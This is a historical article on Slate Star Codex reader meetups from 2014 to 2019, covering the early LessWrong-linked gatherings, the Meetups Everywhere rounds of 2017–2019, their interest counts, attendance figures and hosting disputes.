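# Slate Star Codex Meetups and the First Meetups Everywhere Rounds, 2017–2020

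## How Slate Star Codex reader meetups began, 2014–2016

Slate Star Codex (SSC) was a blog by Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote under his first and middle names. He published its first post on 12 February 2013 and took the blog offline in June 2020. During those years its readers began to meet in person, at first only where Alexander lived or was travelling. In 2017, 2018 and 2019 he used the blog to recruit volunteer hosts around the world and published all their meetups in a single list, a drive he called Meetups Everywhere. His later blog, Astral Codex Ten, has run the same drive since 2021.

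Alexander wrote long essays on psychiatry, medicine, politics, philosophy and the reliability of scientific research. He had already made a name as "Yvain" on LessWrong (LW), a web forum about clear reasoning that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Many of SSC's early readers belonged to the rationalist community, a social network that had grown up around the forum and related blogs. Others did not, or belonged with reservations. Before one meetup in 2016, a reader jokingly asked whether people who considered Alexander, rather than Yudkowsky, "the rightful caliph" could come too.

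### The LessWrong groups

LessWrong readers had been meeting for some time before the blog existed. Their monthly San Francisco Bay Area gathering started in a Berkeley coffee shop and then moved to a restaurant, according to *Monthly San Francisco Bay Area meetup* (2012). For the following month, Nisan proposed in *Monthly Bay Area meetup* that the group move to a café on the university campus instead. A reply to that notice describes the usual crowd as Berkeley regulars, people from San Francisco, a few from the South Bay, first-timers and "vagabonds". New York had a midsummer festival, which *[Meetup] NYC Megameetup* describes as a potluck picnic in Central Park, open to anyone who wanted to travel to the city. Three days after Alexander's first post, the forum's events round-up, *Weekly LW Meetups* (2013), listed fourteen places in its title, from Austin to Moscow.

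Meetup hosts on LessWrong entered the date and place in a form on the site, and every Friday a volunteer gathered the coming events into one front-page post. *Weekly LW Meetups* (5 September 2014) lists 24 cities with regularly scheduled groups, including Berkeley, New York, Philadelphia, Seattle, London and Melbourne. Sixteen more places had mailing lists for occasional events. Readers with no group nearby could leave an approximate location on the site to show potential organisers that people in the area were interested. By 2014, LessWrong therefore had most of what a worldwide meetup drive needed, but it added events week by week and never set a common season for them.

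### Michigan, 2014

One of the irregular events on that September list was in Livonia, Michigan, a suburb between Detroit and Ann Arbor. Alexander scheduled it for the afternoon of Sunday 7 September 2014, and it is the earliest event found so far that he advertised to readers of Slate Star Codex.

Alexander, who was living in Michigan, posted the LessWrong notice on 30 August. In *Michigan Meetup* (2014) he called the event "our more-or-less trimonthly Ann Arbor + Detroit area meetup", named himself and a friend as hosts at a private house, and mentioned a guest coming from Canada. There was no set topic, and people could bring games or something to discuss. The blog's own announcement is known from a comment under the LessWrong notice. A reader who lived two hours away and had never posted asked whether strangers could come to meetups. Another commenter replied by quoting Alexander's words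 on the blog, "If you're reading this, you're invited", and added that there was no sign-up, that at least one person who knew nobody usually came, and that earlier meetups had often run for three hours or more, after which two newcomers agreed to be beginners together.

That reply mentions earlier meetups, so the series did not start in September. Alexander had posted another notice on 3 June for a meetup at the same house on 8 June, exactly thirteen weeks earlier. *Southeast Michigan Meetup 6/8* (2014) describes the series as "more-or-less bimonthly" at that point. It says that the hosts were hoping for a couple of new people from Ann Arbor, and that anyone still there at dinnertime would probably go out for sushi "in accordance with the tradition", which implies that the group had already met more than once or twice. An undated notice, *Southeast Michigan*, invites people to "another Detroit/Ann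 Arbor area Less Wrong meetup" at the same house, about six months after the last one, with snacks and informal discussion. A worried comment about the roads suggests it was winter.

The date at which SSC meetups began depends on what counts as one. The Livonia gatherings were LessWrong meetups that had been going for a while, and no blog announcement has turned up for the June event or the undated one. The September meetup had the same host, house and format as the one in June, but Alexander also invited readers of his blog. In a comment under *Any LessWrong readers at the University of Michigan*, someone who ran a Livonia-based group put its size at about fifteen people from the Detroit and Ann Arbor areas. The comment is undated, so the figure may be from before or after the blog started.

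Rationalist meetups in the area were later held in Ann Arbor itself. *Ann Arbor meetup* (2015) announced an August meeting of a "bi-monthly discussion group" at a pizza restaurant the organiser had booked near the university. It explicitly welcomed people who had read none of the community's standard texts and did not think of themselves as LessWrong people. The group had timed its previous event at the restaurant to coincide with a visit by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the organiser was willing to move the August date if another guest was coming through. The following winter, the group used the comments on *Ann Arbor Meetup 2/19/16* (2016) to choose between a university library and a deli across the street from the pizza restaurant, and picked the deli.

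### California and New York, 2015–2016

The next SSC meetups on record are in California, which Alexander was visiting. His post *California Meetups (Rererevised)*, published around the beginning of March 2015, listed four events in three days: Sunday 1 March at an Indian restaurant in Berkeley, Monday evening at the San Jose home of the economist David Friedman, Tuesday lunchtime at picnic tables on Google's campus, and later on Tuesday at picnic tables outside the student union at Stanford University. Alexander marked the Google location "maybe", and the post's title suggests that he had revised the plan several times. An earlier version of the post had disappeared along with its comments.

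He set different terms for different venues. Everyone was welcome in Berkeley and San Jose, including people who seldom read the blog and never commented. The Stanford meetup was mainly for Stanford students, though he was sure a few others would fit in. The Google meetup was limited to employees and anyone with "another way to get in", and he asked readers not to take that as a challenge.

The Berkeley meetup moved from the restaurant he had chosen. A reader who went there and found no meetup asked in the comments what had happened, and another replied that everyone had "wound up decamping to a field on campus". The second reader had also arrived late, and found the field only by walking over with the last few people still eating. Nobody in the thread gave a headcount or a reason for the move. The most likely explanation is that more people came than the restaurant could seat. The LessWrong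 groups in Berkeley had also often met in one place and moved to another, but their organisers named the second location in advance. This time the second location was chosen only after the first had not worked, and nobody posted it on the blog.

Those who did find the field seem to have enjoyed the afternoon. One of them wrote down remarks overheard there, which sounded much like the blog. People said that social science has "almost no incentive to be correct", that there may never have been a schizophrenia drug, and that efforts to publicise the risks of AI had perhaps already done enough.

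The evidence for New York is much thinner. In April 2016, a reader commented that the last SSC meetups in the city had been in late June 2015 and that Alexander tried to be there every year for the summer solstice festivities. The claim about the solstice is plausible, since New York's LessWrong group had held a midsummer festival in 2012. There is no known announcement of the meetups. LessWrong's round-up of 26 June, *Weekly LW Meetups* (2015), lists New York among the cities with a regular group but includes no separate event there. The meetups could have already happened by then, or Alexander could have announced them only on his blog. The comment is the only evidence for them, but its author wrote in the plural and gave the month without hesitation, and no other reader objected. This makes the meetups probable, but it doesn't show where they were or who came.

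Alexander was back in the Bay Area in April 2016. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Bay Area Meetups 2016* (2016) lists almost the same circuit as the year before: Berkeley on Sunday afternoon, the same San Jose house on Monday evening, Google at lunchtime on Tuesday and Stanford early that evening. The Berkeley meetup was now in the office of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that came out of the same community and teaches reasoning skills in workshops. The Google and Stanford meetups had moved from picnic tables to a café and a food court. The Stanford meetup was now open to everybody, and Alexander encouraged people to come even if they disagreed with him or felt unlike the usual reader.

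Google remained closed to outsiders, but by then its employees had set up an internal mailing list to discuss the blog. A reader at another large technology firm complained that it had no such list. Another reader was due to start at Google two weeks after the meetup.

These events were deliberately unstructured. In 2016 a reader asked whether Alexander gave a speech or whether people just hovered around him with questions. "No organized activity," he answered on Slate Star Codex. "Everyone just hangs out." He was thinking of reading aloud from *Unsong*, the novel he was serializing online, but he had never tried that and wanted to see first whether anyone was interested.

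Local readers did most of the practical work. They lent houses and offices and corrected directions. One posted a picture of the bike racks near the Stanford tables because there had been "some confusion last time", and guessed that people would stay until at least eight. Another offered a nearby rationalist group house to anyone who wanted to keep talking afterward. The house normally hosted a LessWrong meetup on Tuesdays but had cancelled that week's because it clashed with Alexander's. Newcomers could still get lost. One reader posted from the food court that he could see only "tables of nerds that look like all the other tables of nerds", and learned from the replies that he was two hours early.

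The cancelled Tuesday shows how close the two sets of meetups were, but LessWrong's was weekly and would be back the following Tuesday, while the SSC meetup depended on Alexander being in town. When a prospective Stanford student asked whether there were regular meetups at the university, a student who had followed the blog for about a year replied that there had been none in that time. Neighbouring movements did meet regularly. An organiser of Stanford's effective altruism group, part of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, said the group met two or three times a week and also pointed to the weekly LessWrong meetup.

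### Requests from elsewhere

Each announcement of a California meetup drew comments from readers elsewhere. Under the 2015 post on Slate Star Codex, a reader suspected that there would "never be a meetup in or near Philadelphia". Requests came faster in 2016. Readers asked whether Alexander could come up to Seattle for a day or two, hold a meetup in southern California the next time he visited family there, or get in touch if he was ever in New York. One wrote from Singapore that many people wanted to meet him there. Another, in Amsterdam, offered to be the local contact if he wanted to organise something in Europe. A reader in South Florida complained that nobody ever held rationalist meetups there.

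Several of these places already had a group that a reader of the blog could have joined. Philadelphia and Seattle were on LessWrong's list of regular meetups in both September 2014 and June 2015, and Seattle also had a rationality reading group in the summer of 2015. New York and West Los Angeles had regular groups too, and Singapore had a mailing list. Of the places named in the comments, only Florida was missing from both lists, and the closest meetups to Amsterdam were a series in Utrecht. Some of the readers who asked may not have known about the groups, and others may have known but not wanted to go, since a forum's study group is different from an afternoon with a favourite writer.

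Most of the requests were invitations to Alexander, who could not have accepted many of them because he had a job in Michigan and went to California only about once a year. But a few readers were already thinking of meetups without him. In 2015 one wrote that it would be "cool to host a meet up in my area", and asked what usually happened at meetups and whether there was a set reading to discuss. Nobody in the thread replied. Alexander's answer a year later, that everyone just hangs out, would have been encouraging, because the host of an event with no speaker or programme needs little more than a time, a place and some way of telling people.

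The last of these was the hard part for a reader acting alone. The blog's comment threads were the only place where SSC readers from the same region could count on encountering each other, and they did so by accident, under posts about other places. The complaint about South Florida drew a sympathetic reply, several jokes about the state, and a casual mention from one reader of being in Tampa. Nothing more happened until the following spring, when Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups Everywhere* (2017) listed a Miami meetup at a coffee shop on a Saturday afternoon.

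## The 2017 and 2018 rounds: volunteers in the comments, 62 cities and then 85

The list that included Miami came from a survey in which Alexander asked his readers whether they wanted a meetup in their city. He published *SSC Survey 2017 Results* on 17 March 2017. Ten days later, in *SSC Meetup*, he listed seventy cities where at least ten people wanted a meetup, with the number for each. New York led with 195, followed by San Francisco (148), Boston (144) and London (121). Washington, Seattle and Chicago also reached a hundred, and these seven cities accounted for two-fifths of the roughly 2,300 people on the list. Nearly half of the cities had fewer than twenty.

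These interest counts were approximate. A reader in Denmark found in the survey data that Copenhagen's 13 included everyone who had given Denmark as their country, some of whom lived hours away. Alexander replied that he had tried to "save" cities with eight or nine people by adding their neighbours, then decided against it but forgot to reverse the change for Copenhagen. At least one Oxford resident had answered "London" because it was more likely to support an event. The counts also excluded readers who hadn't taken the survey, several of whom said so in the comments.

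One reader divided each city's count of interested people by its population. Berkeley had 36 per 100,000 inhabitants and New York just over two, though the ranking depended heavily on where each city's boundary was drawn. Two years later, in the comments on Slate Star Codex's *Meetups Everywhere 2019* (2019), another reader repeated the calculation with metropolitan populations, and Oxford, Cambridge and Ann Arbor took the first three places.

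### From comment to listing

Under Alexander's plan, readers would volunteer in the comments and he would publish all the details about a week later. Hosts only had to pick a coffee shop they liked, send him the address and name a time. He wrote that it would be dumb if nobody got a meetup because everyone felt "too awkward and low-status to volunteer". Private houses and food courts had worked well in the past, restaurants less well and bars badly.

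He was much stricter about details. After the first replies came in, he added a note to the call saying that an offer counted only if it was unambiguous and included an address, a date and a time. He then added a second note saying he was serious. He could not announce a meeting "in Chicago at Bob's house" and expect people to come, and he did not want hosts to post something vague and wait for others in their city to suggest a better time. A vague offer also left other readers in that city unsure whether to volunteer.

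In Phoenix, for example, which had an interest count of 17, the first volunteer suggested meeting anywhere on the university campus, somewhere in the north of the city, or perhaps at a picnic while the weather held. Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex, "I need a real place and time, or it doesn't count." The volunteer apologised for misreading the instructions and chose noon on Saturday 8 April in a public park. The meetup was listed without contact details. A reader noticed and said he would come anyway but would leave after half an hour if he found nobody. The host then supplied an email address, promised to bring a sign, and narrowed the location to the grass west of the playground. Afterwards the host reported on Slate Star Codex that the meeting had been a success and that Phoenix now had a mailing list.

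When two people volunteered for the same city, Alexander mostly chose the first, but he reserved the right to prefer someone he knew, someone who had run meetups before, or someone with a better venue. The volunteers often settled it themselves. Two Seattle hosts agreed by email that one would take the end of April and the other would wait until June. In Berlin, a newcomer registered a Saturday meetup without knowing that the city already had a LessWrong group, which had planned its own for the Sunday. A reader was sad to see two events in a city with so few rationalists. The newcomer pointed out that he had registered first, as the call had told him to, but he and the other organiser had already agreed on the Sunday.

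Existing groups could take part more easily. Most people who wanted an SSC meetup had told the survey that they would settle for a general rationalist one, so a LessWrong group could list its next meeting, provided that it made newcomers welcome. In Los Angeles, a volunteer had proposed a coffee shop, but agreed to merge with the weekly LessWrong meetup when a regular asked why they couldn't. Someone else pointed out that the group met every Wednesday, so blog readers who meant to come once would scatter over several weeks unless one date became "the Schelling Wednesday". A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without communicating, because each expects the others to choose it. The whole list worked on the same principle, and Alexander used the term himself when he told hosts that nothing would get done unless there was a Schelling point for who had to do it, and that this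 was the host.

He published the list on 3 April, with meetups scheduled in 62 cities in 16 countries. Fourteen entries are marked "LW", meaning that an existing LessWrong group had agreed to welcome SSC readers on that date. The mark is missing from some entries that involved existing groups, including Montreal, whose host pointed out that the city's LessWrong group was running the event, and London, whose entry came from the organiser of the city's long-standing rationalist meetup.

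Alexander kept adding cities after publication, including London, Dublin and São Paulo, and the list now covers 64. Of the 69 cities with an interest count in the call, 59 found a host. The other five cities on the list (Amsterdam, Budapest, Fullerton in California, Istanbul and Miami) had no interest count, only a reader willing to show up and see who came. A reader in eastern Africa also arranged an online meetup.

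The list opened by advising hosts to bring a sign and blank name tags, collect email addresses, and set the date of the second meetup during the first, which Alexander thought was ten times easier than doing it later by email. He advised against planning any "fun" activity for a first meeting, since people would probably just want to talk.

### How many came

Alexander predicted that a quarter of the people who had expressed interest would attend, which meant about 49 people in New York and three in a city with a count of 12. So he advised readers in cities with counts below 20 not to volunteer unless they could accept a good chance that only one or two others would show up.

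Austin's April 2017 report counted 32 people, about three times the forecast of 11, which was a quarter of the 43 who had expressed interest. Regulars from the city's weekly LessWrong meetup came too, but at least 20 of the 32 were new faces. In the summer of 2018 the organiser recalled a slightly higher turnout of about 40, "very close to our expressed interest of 43", and told other hosts to find venues with room for more than a quarter of the people who expressed interest.

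Other figures come from a reader who emailed the hosts of the earliest meetups and posted their answers under the list on Slate Star Codex. The Helsinki and Oxford groups reported their figures separately, and people from Kansas City and Rochester gave theirs from memory a year later.

| City | Interest count | A quarter of it | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 44 | 11 | about 20 |
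| Austin | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| Helsinki | 33 | 8 | 20 |
| Ann Arbor | 23 | 6 | 12–14 |
| Salt Lake City | 23 | 6 | 8 |
| Oxford | 18 | 4–5 | about 12 |
| Raleigh | 17 | 4 | 9 |
| Kansas City | 14 | 3–4 | 3 |
| Copenhagen | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Canberra | 12 | 3 | 10–11 |
| Rochester, New York | 12 | 3 | 5–6 |

Together these cities had 252 interested people and drew about 135, a little over half. Only Kansas City and Copenhagen fell short of the forecast, and Copenhagen's count was the inflated one. Hosts with a good turnout may have been quicker to report it, although the Copenhagen host did report that two people had talked for two hours and enjoyed it. None of the hosts in New York, San Francisco, Boston or London posted a number, so the forecast was not tested in the cities where it predicted large turnouts.

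The prediction may still have been right about the people who had asked for a meetup, since attendance also included members of existing groups, friends of the host and readers who had skipped the survey, and nobody counted them separately. But a quarter was too low for a host choosing a table, and Alexander still kept the figure in 2018.

### The 2018 round

Alexander posted the second call on Slate Star Codex in late July 2018. He wrote that a couple of the previous year's groups had survived or reported lasting increases in membership, which sounded to him like a success. He reused the 2017 interest counts, merging Oakland into Berkeley and Mountain View into San Jose, so hosts were working from numbers more than a year old. A volunteer in Manchester, which had missed the threshold of ten in the survey, was sure the city had since passed it.

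The main change was in how Alexander chose between rival hosts. Instead of first come, first served, he said he would give priority to people he knew, to experienced hosts and "especially" to any existing group for SSC, LessWrong or effective altruism. In Cologne, a reader proposed meeting at a Starbucks, but the organiser of the local rationalist group replied that the city already had a meetup and invited him to its mailing list, and the established group got the listing.

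Existing groups still had to name a date. San Francisco's organisers said they met every Monday and anyone could drop by, but Alexander refused to treat this as an offer until he had an exact date to give readers. He accepted when somebody suggested Monday the 13th. In Wellington, where interest had faded after a few irregular meetups, a volunteer offered to start contacting everyone who had come before. Alexander told him to send a time and an address and use the blog to reach them.

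The new list was out by 9 August. It originally gave 77 cities and one ship in 23 countries, according to the text preserved in the show notes of *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018), from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, which reads the blog's posts aloud. The ship was the USS Iowa, a museum battleship in Los Angeles, where a reader was offering a tour. Some entries still had problems that day. Portland's host had disguised his email address with a letter-substitution cipher that Alexander could not read ("seriously, ROT12?!"), and Copenhagen's readers were debating where to meet.

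Late volunteers, including hosts in Columbus, Moscow, Chennai and Atlanta, then wrote in. The later version, Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2018* (2018), lists 85 cities in 25 countries, plus the ship. The countries added since 2017 included India, with three cities, and China, Russia, Ukraine and Costa Rica, with one each. Madrid was also new. Three readers there had found one another in the comments of the 2017 call and decided they were too few, but by 2018 the city had a group. Eight cities from the 2017 list, including Dallas, Minneapolis and Warsaw, did not return.

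The totals of 62 and 85 count cities where meetups were scheduled, whether or not they took place. The host in Escazú, Costa Rica, warned a few days ahead that he would cancel because the only person who had contacted him would be abroad. In Vancouver, a reader looked for the meetup in and around the central library, waited inside, and went home without finding it. The totals also leave out a few meetups that did happen. Oslo's readers met on 1 April 2017, two days before the first list came out, and a library threw them out for being too loud.

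By the second round the blog had also stopped keeping its own permanent directory. Its "meetups" tab had once opened a separate list, but in 2018 it redirected to a map on LessWrong, filtered to show only groups tagged as SSC. The August list linked to this map for readers who wanted to search by location. The map brought together the groups of two overlapping communities and let organisers post events all year, but it confused people at first. One reader looking for San Francisco's weekly meetup found nothing, because the group was tagged LessWrong and the filter hid it. Another had already created a duplicate group for the city and could not work out how to delete it.

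LessWrong's traffic data was also useful. When a volunteer in Istanbul doubted that anyone else there read either site, someone with access to the figures replied that LessWrong had received 120 hits from the city in the past week, compared with about 200 each from Austin and Denver, which both had healthy groups. They suggested picking a café and bringing a good book, and the volunteer chose a café.

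### Icebreakers, politics and private houses

The sharpest argument of the 2017 round was about the Philadelphia meetup. Its host had written in a private Facebook group that he might open by asking why the community was so white and male, and that the group would have failed if only white men came. Another reader copied this into the comments on Slate Star Codex and asked Alexander whether he was comfortable with it. One commenter cited the survey, in which 88.5% of readers were white and 89.6% male, and said he would doubt he was at an SSC meetup if the crowd looked different. Another said he would now be very careful about what he said there.

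In a long reply, the host wrote that he had not meant those remarks for the people attending and that friends had already talked him out of the question. He was concerned because women and people of colour had told him they felt talked down to at rationalist events. He now planned to greet anyone who looked lonely, hand out some apolitical icebreakers and otherwise leave people alone.

The complaint came up again under the April list, this time with a request that Alexander set guidelines. Few people defended the question as an opener, but few wanted rules about it either. One reader disliked it but did not want Alexander policing what organisers said. Another objected, more practically, that the people who could explain their absence would not be there to do so. An organiser who described herself as an Asian woman, and whose other attendees had all been white men, could not see how asking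 would help. Alexander did not reply in either thread, and since he had never claimed any authority over the meetups beyond choosing which ones to list, each host still decided whether to ask the question.

In 2018 a reader asked what people at meetups were like, given that the blog's comment section, and especially its Reddit forum, had a reputation for certain political leanings. Replies on the blog described milder gatherings. Canberra's host said he was the only right-winger at his own meetup, in a group he called pretty far left, and found the discussion more respectful than anything online. A British organiser said attendees were mostly close to the Liberal Democrats, the country's centrist liberal party, and never argued. Someone who had attended both Budapest meetups hated talking about politics but found the amount bearable.

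One reader who answered differently had attended only one large meetup, where someone defended the white nationalist Richard Spencer at length in a crowded coffee shop. The reader had been wary of SSC meetups ever since, though they had become good friends with someone else who was there. A few volunteered anecdotes can't show what was typical, but they suggest that a meetup's politics were closer to its city's than to the comment section's, and that with no rules or moderator, one guest could spoil the afternoon.

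There was a less heated disagreement about venues. A lukewarm reader in Phoenix asked hosts not to use private homes, because he found it intimidating to meet strangers at a stranger's house and to have to text the host first. That year's Phoenix host, who was offering his home, asked him to imagine how it felt to have strangers arrive at "THE ACTUAL PLACE THAT YOU LIVE". They parted on good terms, and the reader promised to come to a later meetup.

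### The groups that lasted

San Diego was the clearest success of the first round. Its SSC group started with the 2017 meetup and a year later had around 25 active members and about three events a month. Helsinki's readers kept meeting monthly, usually with five to twenty people. In Salt Lake City, eight people met at a restaurant in April 2017, and meetups there still drew six to eight in 2019.

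Miami's group kept going with far fewer people. It settled on the second Saturday of each month, and by the summer of 2018 it had never had more than seven people at once. One reader who tried to join in 2017 had trouble with a broken parking meter and then couldn't find anyone in the café. Someone, quite possibly the same reader, reported that five people at the August 2018 meetup talked for two hours about AI, cryonics and life extension, and that the parking garage cost four dollars. In 2019, three or four people usually came.

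The groups that came out of the 2018 round followed a similar course, according to comments on Slate Star Codex the next year. Northampton, a small college town in Massachusetts, had twelve people at its first meetup and then usually four to seven, although most of the original dozen still came occasionally. Columbus went from about ten to four or five. Lexington, Kentucky, kept three regulars and an occasional fourth, and Bangalore's group was still meeting after a year. A host could therefore expect to keep roughly half of the people who came to the first meetup. These reports come from organisers who were still active and reading the blog, so they overstate how often groups survived.

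Other groups faded. Rochester's five or six readers talked for an hour and a half in 2017, ran out of things to say and did not meet again before a different volunteer tried in 2018. Boston had the third-highest interest count in the world, but its organiser suspended the meetups for lack of attendance and was waiting for the blog to advertise them regularly again. Brisbane was on both lists and met monthly for a time, but by 2022 the group met only "whenever there's a Meetups Everywhere", according to its entry in Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere 2022* (2022).

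## The 2019 round: a US tour, a meetup coordinator and the first attendance figures

The attendance figures for the first two rounds came from whichever hosts happened to comment. In 2019 Alexander asked every host in advance to count the people who came, and Mingyuan collected the counts. She had first gone to a meetup four years earlier, as a nervous college student, and now lived in a rationalist group house in the San Francisco Bay Area. Alexander introduced her to readers as "Director Of Meetups". He also toured American cities himself, including some where nobody had offered to host.

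### A coordinator, and cafés without hosts

Mingyuan took over much of the work of getting details from hosts. In the comments on Slate Star Codex, she asked hosts in Pune, Melbourne, Atlanta and West Lafayette, Indiana, to choose later dates, because the list would not come out until about 9 September and readers would hear of their meetups too late. When a San Diego host offered 26 August, which had already passed, she suggested that he join another volunteer's meetup at the same park on 29 September.

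After the list was published, she discouraged changes. When a host in Tampa wanted to switch cafés, she pointed out that many people read the blog through a feed and would never see the correction, and he kept the original café.

Slate Star Codex's *SSC Meetups 2019* (2019) lists 111 cities in 32 countries, 26 more cities than the year before. Asterisks mark fourteen cities where nobody had volunteered but Mingyuan suspected there were readers. She chose a time and place for each as a Schelling point. The time was 2 pm on Saturday 21 September, except in Warsaw, where it was noon. Nine of the places were Starbucks branches. Alexander warned that these meetups would have no organiser and that nobody might come, and he asked anyone who went to be punctual, wear something blue on top and bring a sign if possible.

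Readers soon came forward to host in some of these cities, including Dublin and Victoria, British Columbia, which then lost their asterisks. The host in Victoria called the method "weirdly effective social engineering". Two people turned up in Brussels, and one of them offered to organise future meetups. In Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, a professor, three graduate students and three undergraduates played a logic game and talked, but they were lukewarm about meeting again. Several readers there had already found one another in the comments, so they were not relying on the list alone.

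The Warsaw meetup went less well. A reader who arrived ten minutes late found one other person, who left after twenty minutes. He had not noticed what the asterisks meant. No reports have turned up from the other eleven cities.

### Home addresses

Alexander still required an exact address from every host. One reader was willing to hold a meetup at home but did not want the address on the blog, and suggested that guests could email for it. A second had the same reaction. A third thought the rule was only meant to ensure that hosts had a definite place in mind, and advised posting whatever details privacy allowed and seeing whether Alexander objected. He didn't reply in the thread.

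The list gives full street addresses for at least seven private homes, all of which the hosts posted themselves. Other hosts found ways around the rule. In Kitchener-Waterloo, Ontario, the host arranged to meet people on a school field with some frisbees and walk them to an apartment half a block away. Portland's regular group met at a private home and emailed out the location, but for this round it chose a yard full of food carts.

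A volunteer in Vienna gave only the street and district of his flat and offered to email the full address. The city's established group then proposed a meeting room with a full address and got the listing. No entry in the published list asks readers to write in for a home address. Some people may have decided not to host because they would have had to publish theirs, but nobody counted them.

### Twelve stops in three weeks

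Alexander hoped that his presence would draw more people, and he wanted to learn how best to guide the community. His schedule ran from Boston on 20 September to Orange County, California, on 11 October, with stops in New York, Philadelphia, Washington, Ann Arbor, Chicago, Austin, Portland, Seattle, Fairbanks and Berkeley. He called these "especially promising cities". He told their hosts to avoid cafés and small apartments, since more than a hundred people might come to the biggest meetups, and offered to help anyone who had a great location but needed money. Austin's organisers moved their meetup from Sunday to Monday so that Scott Aaronson could attend.

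In the *SSC Meetups Everywhere Retrospective*, Alexander called the trip "exhausting"; he had met a lot of people for about three minutes each. Chicago's readers met in a gym, and in Fairbanks someone who had never read the blog came to get an autograph for a brother who read it. Boston's organisers set up a prediction market, in which people bet on an outcome, to estimate how many guests to plan for, but they were still wrong by a factor of two.

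### How many came

Mingyuan surveyed the organisers afterwards. Organisers of 81 of the 111 planned meetups reported that their meetups had happened, and Alexander did not know what had become of the other 30. Total attendance was 1,476. Boston had 140 people, New York 120 and Berkeley 105, so these three meetups, all on the tour, accounted for about a quarter of the total.

Confirmed meetups drew a mean of about 18 people, or about 14 without the three largest. About twenty drew up to five people, thirty drew between five and ten, and the remaining thirty drew more than ten. The median was therefore between five and ten, and the thirty largest meetups had at least seven-tenths of all attendees.

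Tel Aviv had 25 attendees, Bangalore and Oslo nine each, and Seoul four. The Seoul host had volunteered even though the city's interest count was zero. The host pointed out that the count was clearly wrong, because at least one interested reader had kept quiet, assuming there were no others.

The number of meetups that took place is less certain than the survey suggests. The 14 cities with asterisks had no organiser to answer the survey, so they could account for nearly half of the missing 30, but people did meet in at least three of them. The responses also included a Montreal meetup with an attendance of zero. Its organiser had cancelled it and told at least one person who had registered on Facebook, but a couple still came, rang the intercom three times, could not understand the answer, and went home.

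The host was the only person at a meetup in Medellín, Colombia. He had been unsure whether the city had any other readers, and Mingyuan had told him that at worst he would spend a couple of hours reading in a café. He did that, and wrote that he'd had a great time. A second reader got in touch a couple of weeks later.

### How much the round added

Alexander also compared attendance at each meetup with the group's usual attendance. For the 40 meetups with enough data, he also compared the number of new people who signed up to a mailing list with the group's usual attendance.

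| Meetups | Attendance compared with usual | New sign-ups as a share of usual attendance |
|---|---|---|
| All with data | 2.3 times | 77% |
| On the tour | 6.1 times | 170% |
| Elsewhere | 1.6 times | 58% |

The tour has about one-sixth of the weight in the overall figure of 2.3, close to its share of the confirmed meetups. Alexander therefore probably averaged the groups' ratios, which would count a group growing from two people to six as much as one growing from twenty to sixty.

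The baselines were also vague, because many organisers had only a rough idea of how many people usually came and many cities had no regular group. Whether a group had grown could depend on the baseline chosen. According to a local reader, more than 50 people had attended Tel Aviv's meetup in the 2018 round, so the 25 who came in 2019 were fewer than half as many, even if they outnumbered the attendance in an ordinary month.

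The figure for cities off the tour is the better guide to how much being listed raised attendance. One reader, who didn't use Facebook and couldn't work out LessWrong's meetup pages, was unsurprised by the increase because the blog had put all the times in one place. That is probably the main explanation, but nobody collected figures from groups that were not on the list. Some of the growth may also have been seasonal, since hosts in Iowa City and Madison had timed their meetups for when students returned.

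The tour figure reflects both Alexander's presence and his choice of cities. Large cities had many readers who never came to an ordinary meetup but might come once to see him. The effect of a visit was smaller in San Jose, where the hosts usually had 20 to 30 guests and had about 40 the time Alexander announced he was coming.

It is even harder to say how many newcomers stayed. A total of 339 people joined mailing lists, but most organisers had no list or did not report the number. Some read the survey question literally and answered that they had no sign-up sheet and had only asked people for their emails, without saying how many they collected. Alexander thought it implausible that one event had nearly doubled the size of the groups.

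One of the San Jose hosts explained on Slate Star Codex why the ratio of sign-ups to attendance was misleading. Their mailing list had about 80 names, and 20 to 30 of those people came to a typical meetup. Twenty new names would equal most of their usual attendance but lengthen the list by only a quarter. Sign-ups equal to 77% of attendance would eventually add about 24% to it, and even that assumes new subscribers everywhere would come as often as the people already on San Jose's list. In Iowa City, an organiser had tried twice and had a different single guest each time, neither of whom wanted to continue. Alexander said he would probably survey the organisers again the next year to find out how many people had stayed.

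### Seats, welcomes and shared houses

Alexander warned that his advice came from the biggest meetups and might not suit a group of two. He said first that tables and chairs ruin a large meetup, because everyone sits down and talks only to the three or four people nearby. He eventually learned to force people away from the picnic tables and into the rest of the park, where they could move around until they found a conversation they liked.

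Alexander put more emphasis on a line in the 2019 announcement saying that readers were invited even if they were new to the blog, differed from its usual readers or hated "SSC and everything it stands for". Part of this welcome dated from the 2014 Michigan meetup. On the tour, many people told him they had come only because of this reassurance, and he recommended it to anyone planning a meetup, provided it was true.

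He did not count these people, and he could not hear from readers who saw the line and stayed home. Still, the line was easy to include, and commenters expressed the kind of hesitation it addressed. One reader decided to go because of it, but then had a scheduling conflict. Another was still hesitant because nobody had explained what "rationalist" meant, and asked whether the people at meetups were libertarians or followers of Ayn Rand.

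Despite the welcome in the announcement, some readers found the meetups unwelcoming. One newcomer went to what turned out to be a rebranded LessWrong meetup, where most people watched a short lecture and then a word game played by a few others. The newcomer met almost nobody and did not plan to return. Another reader gave up after three or four meetups because the conversation kept turning to computer science and technology jobs.

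Alexander enjoyed the meetups but found many superficial. People discussed their favourite post, their job or something they had read, and went home. He saw much stronger communities in Seattle and the Bay Area, and thought group houses were a large part of the reason. Mingyuan, who counted more than forty rationalist houses in the Bay Area, described neighbours who borrowed tools, went to one another's parties and moved between houses when they wanted a change. After two years, her housemates were like family to her.

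Other commenters were less convinced. One asked what group houses provided that people could not get by socialising while living apart. Another thought they were hard to finance outside expensive cities, since people with money often prefer their own place, and suggested cafés or shared workspaces instead. The houses may have been as much a result of strong communities as a cause. Alexander acknowledged that a city with only 10 or 20 interested people might not be able to have what Seattle had.

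One reader asked how a gathering of mostly strangers could avoid being superficial. Stockholm's group used an article to start the conversation, and Chicago's monthly meetup assigned several readings and opened with a difficult question. A San Jose host, however, would have been less inclined to attend a meetup with a set topic.

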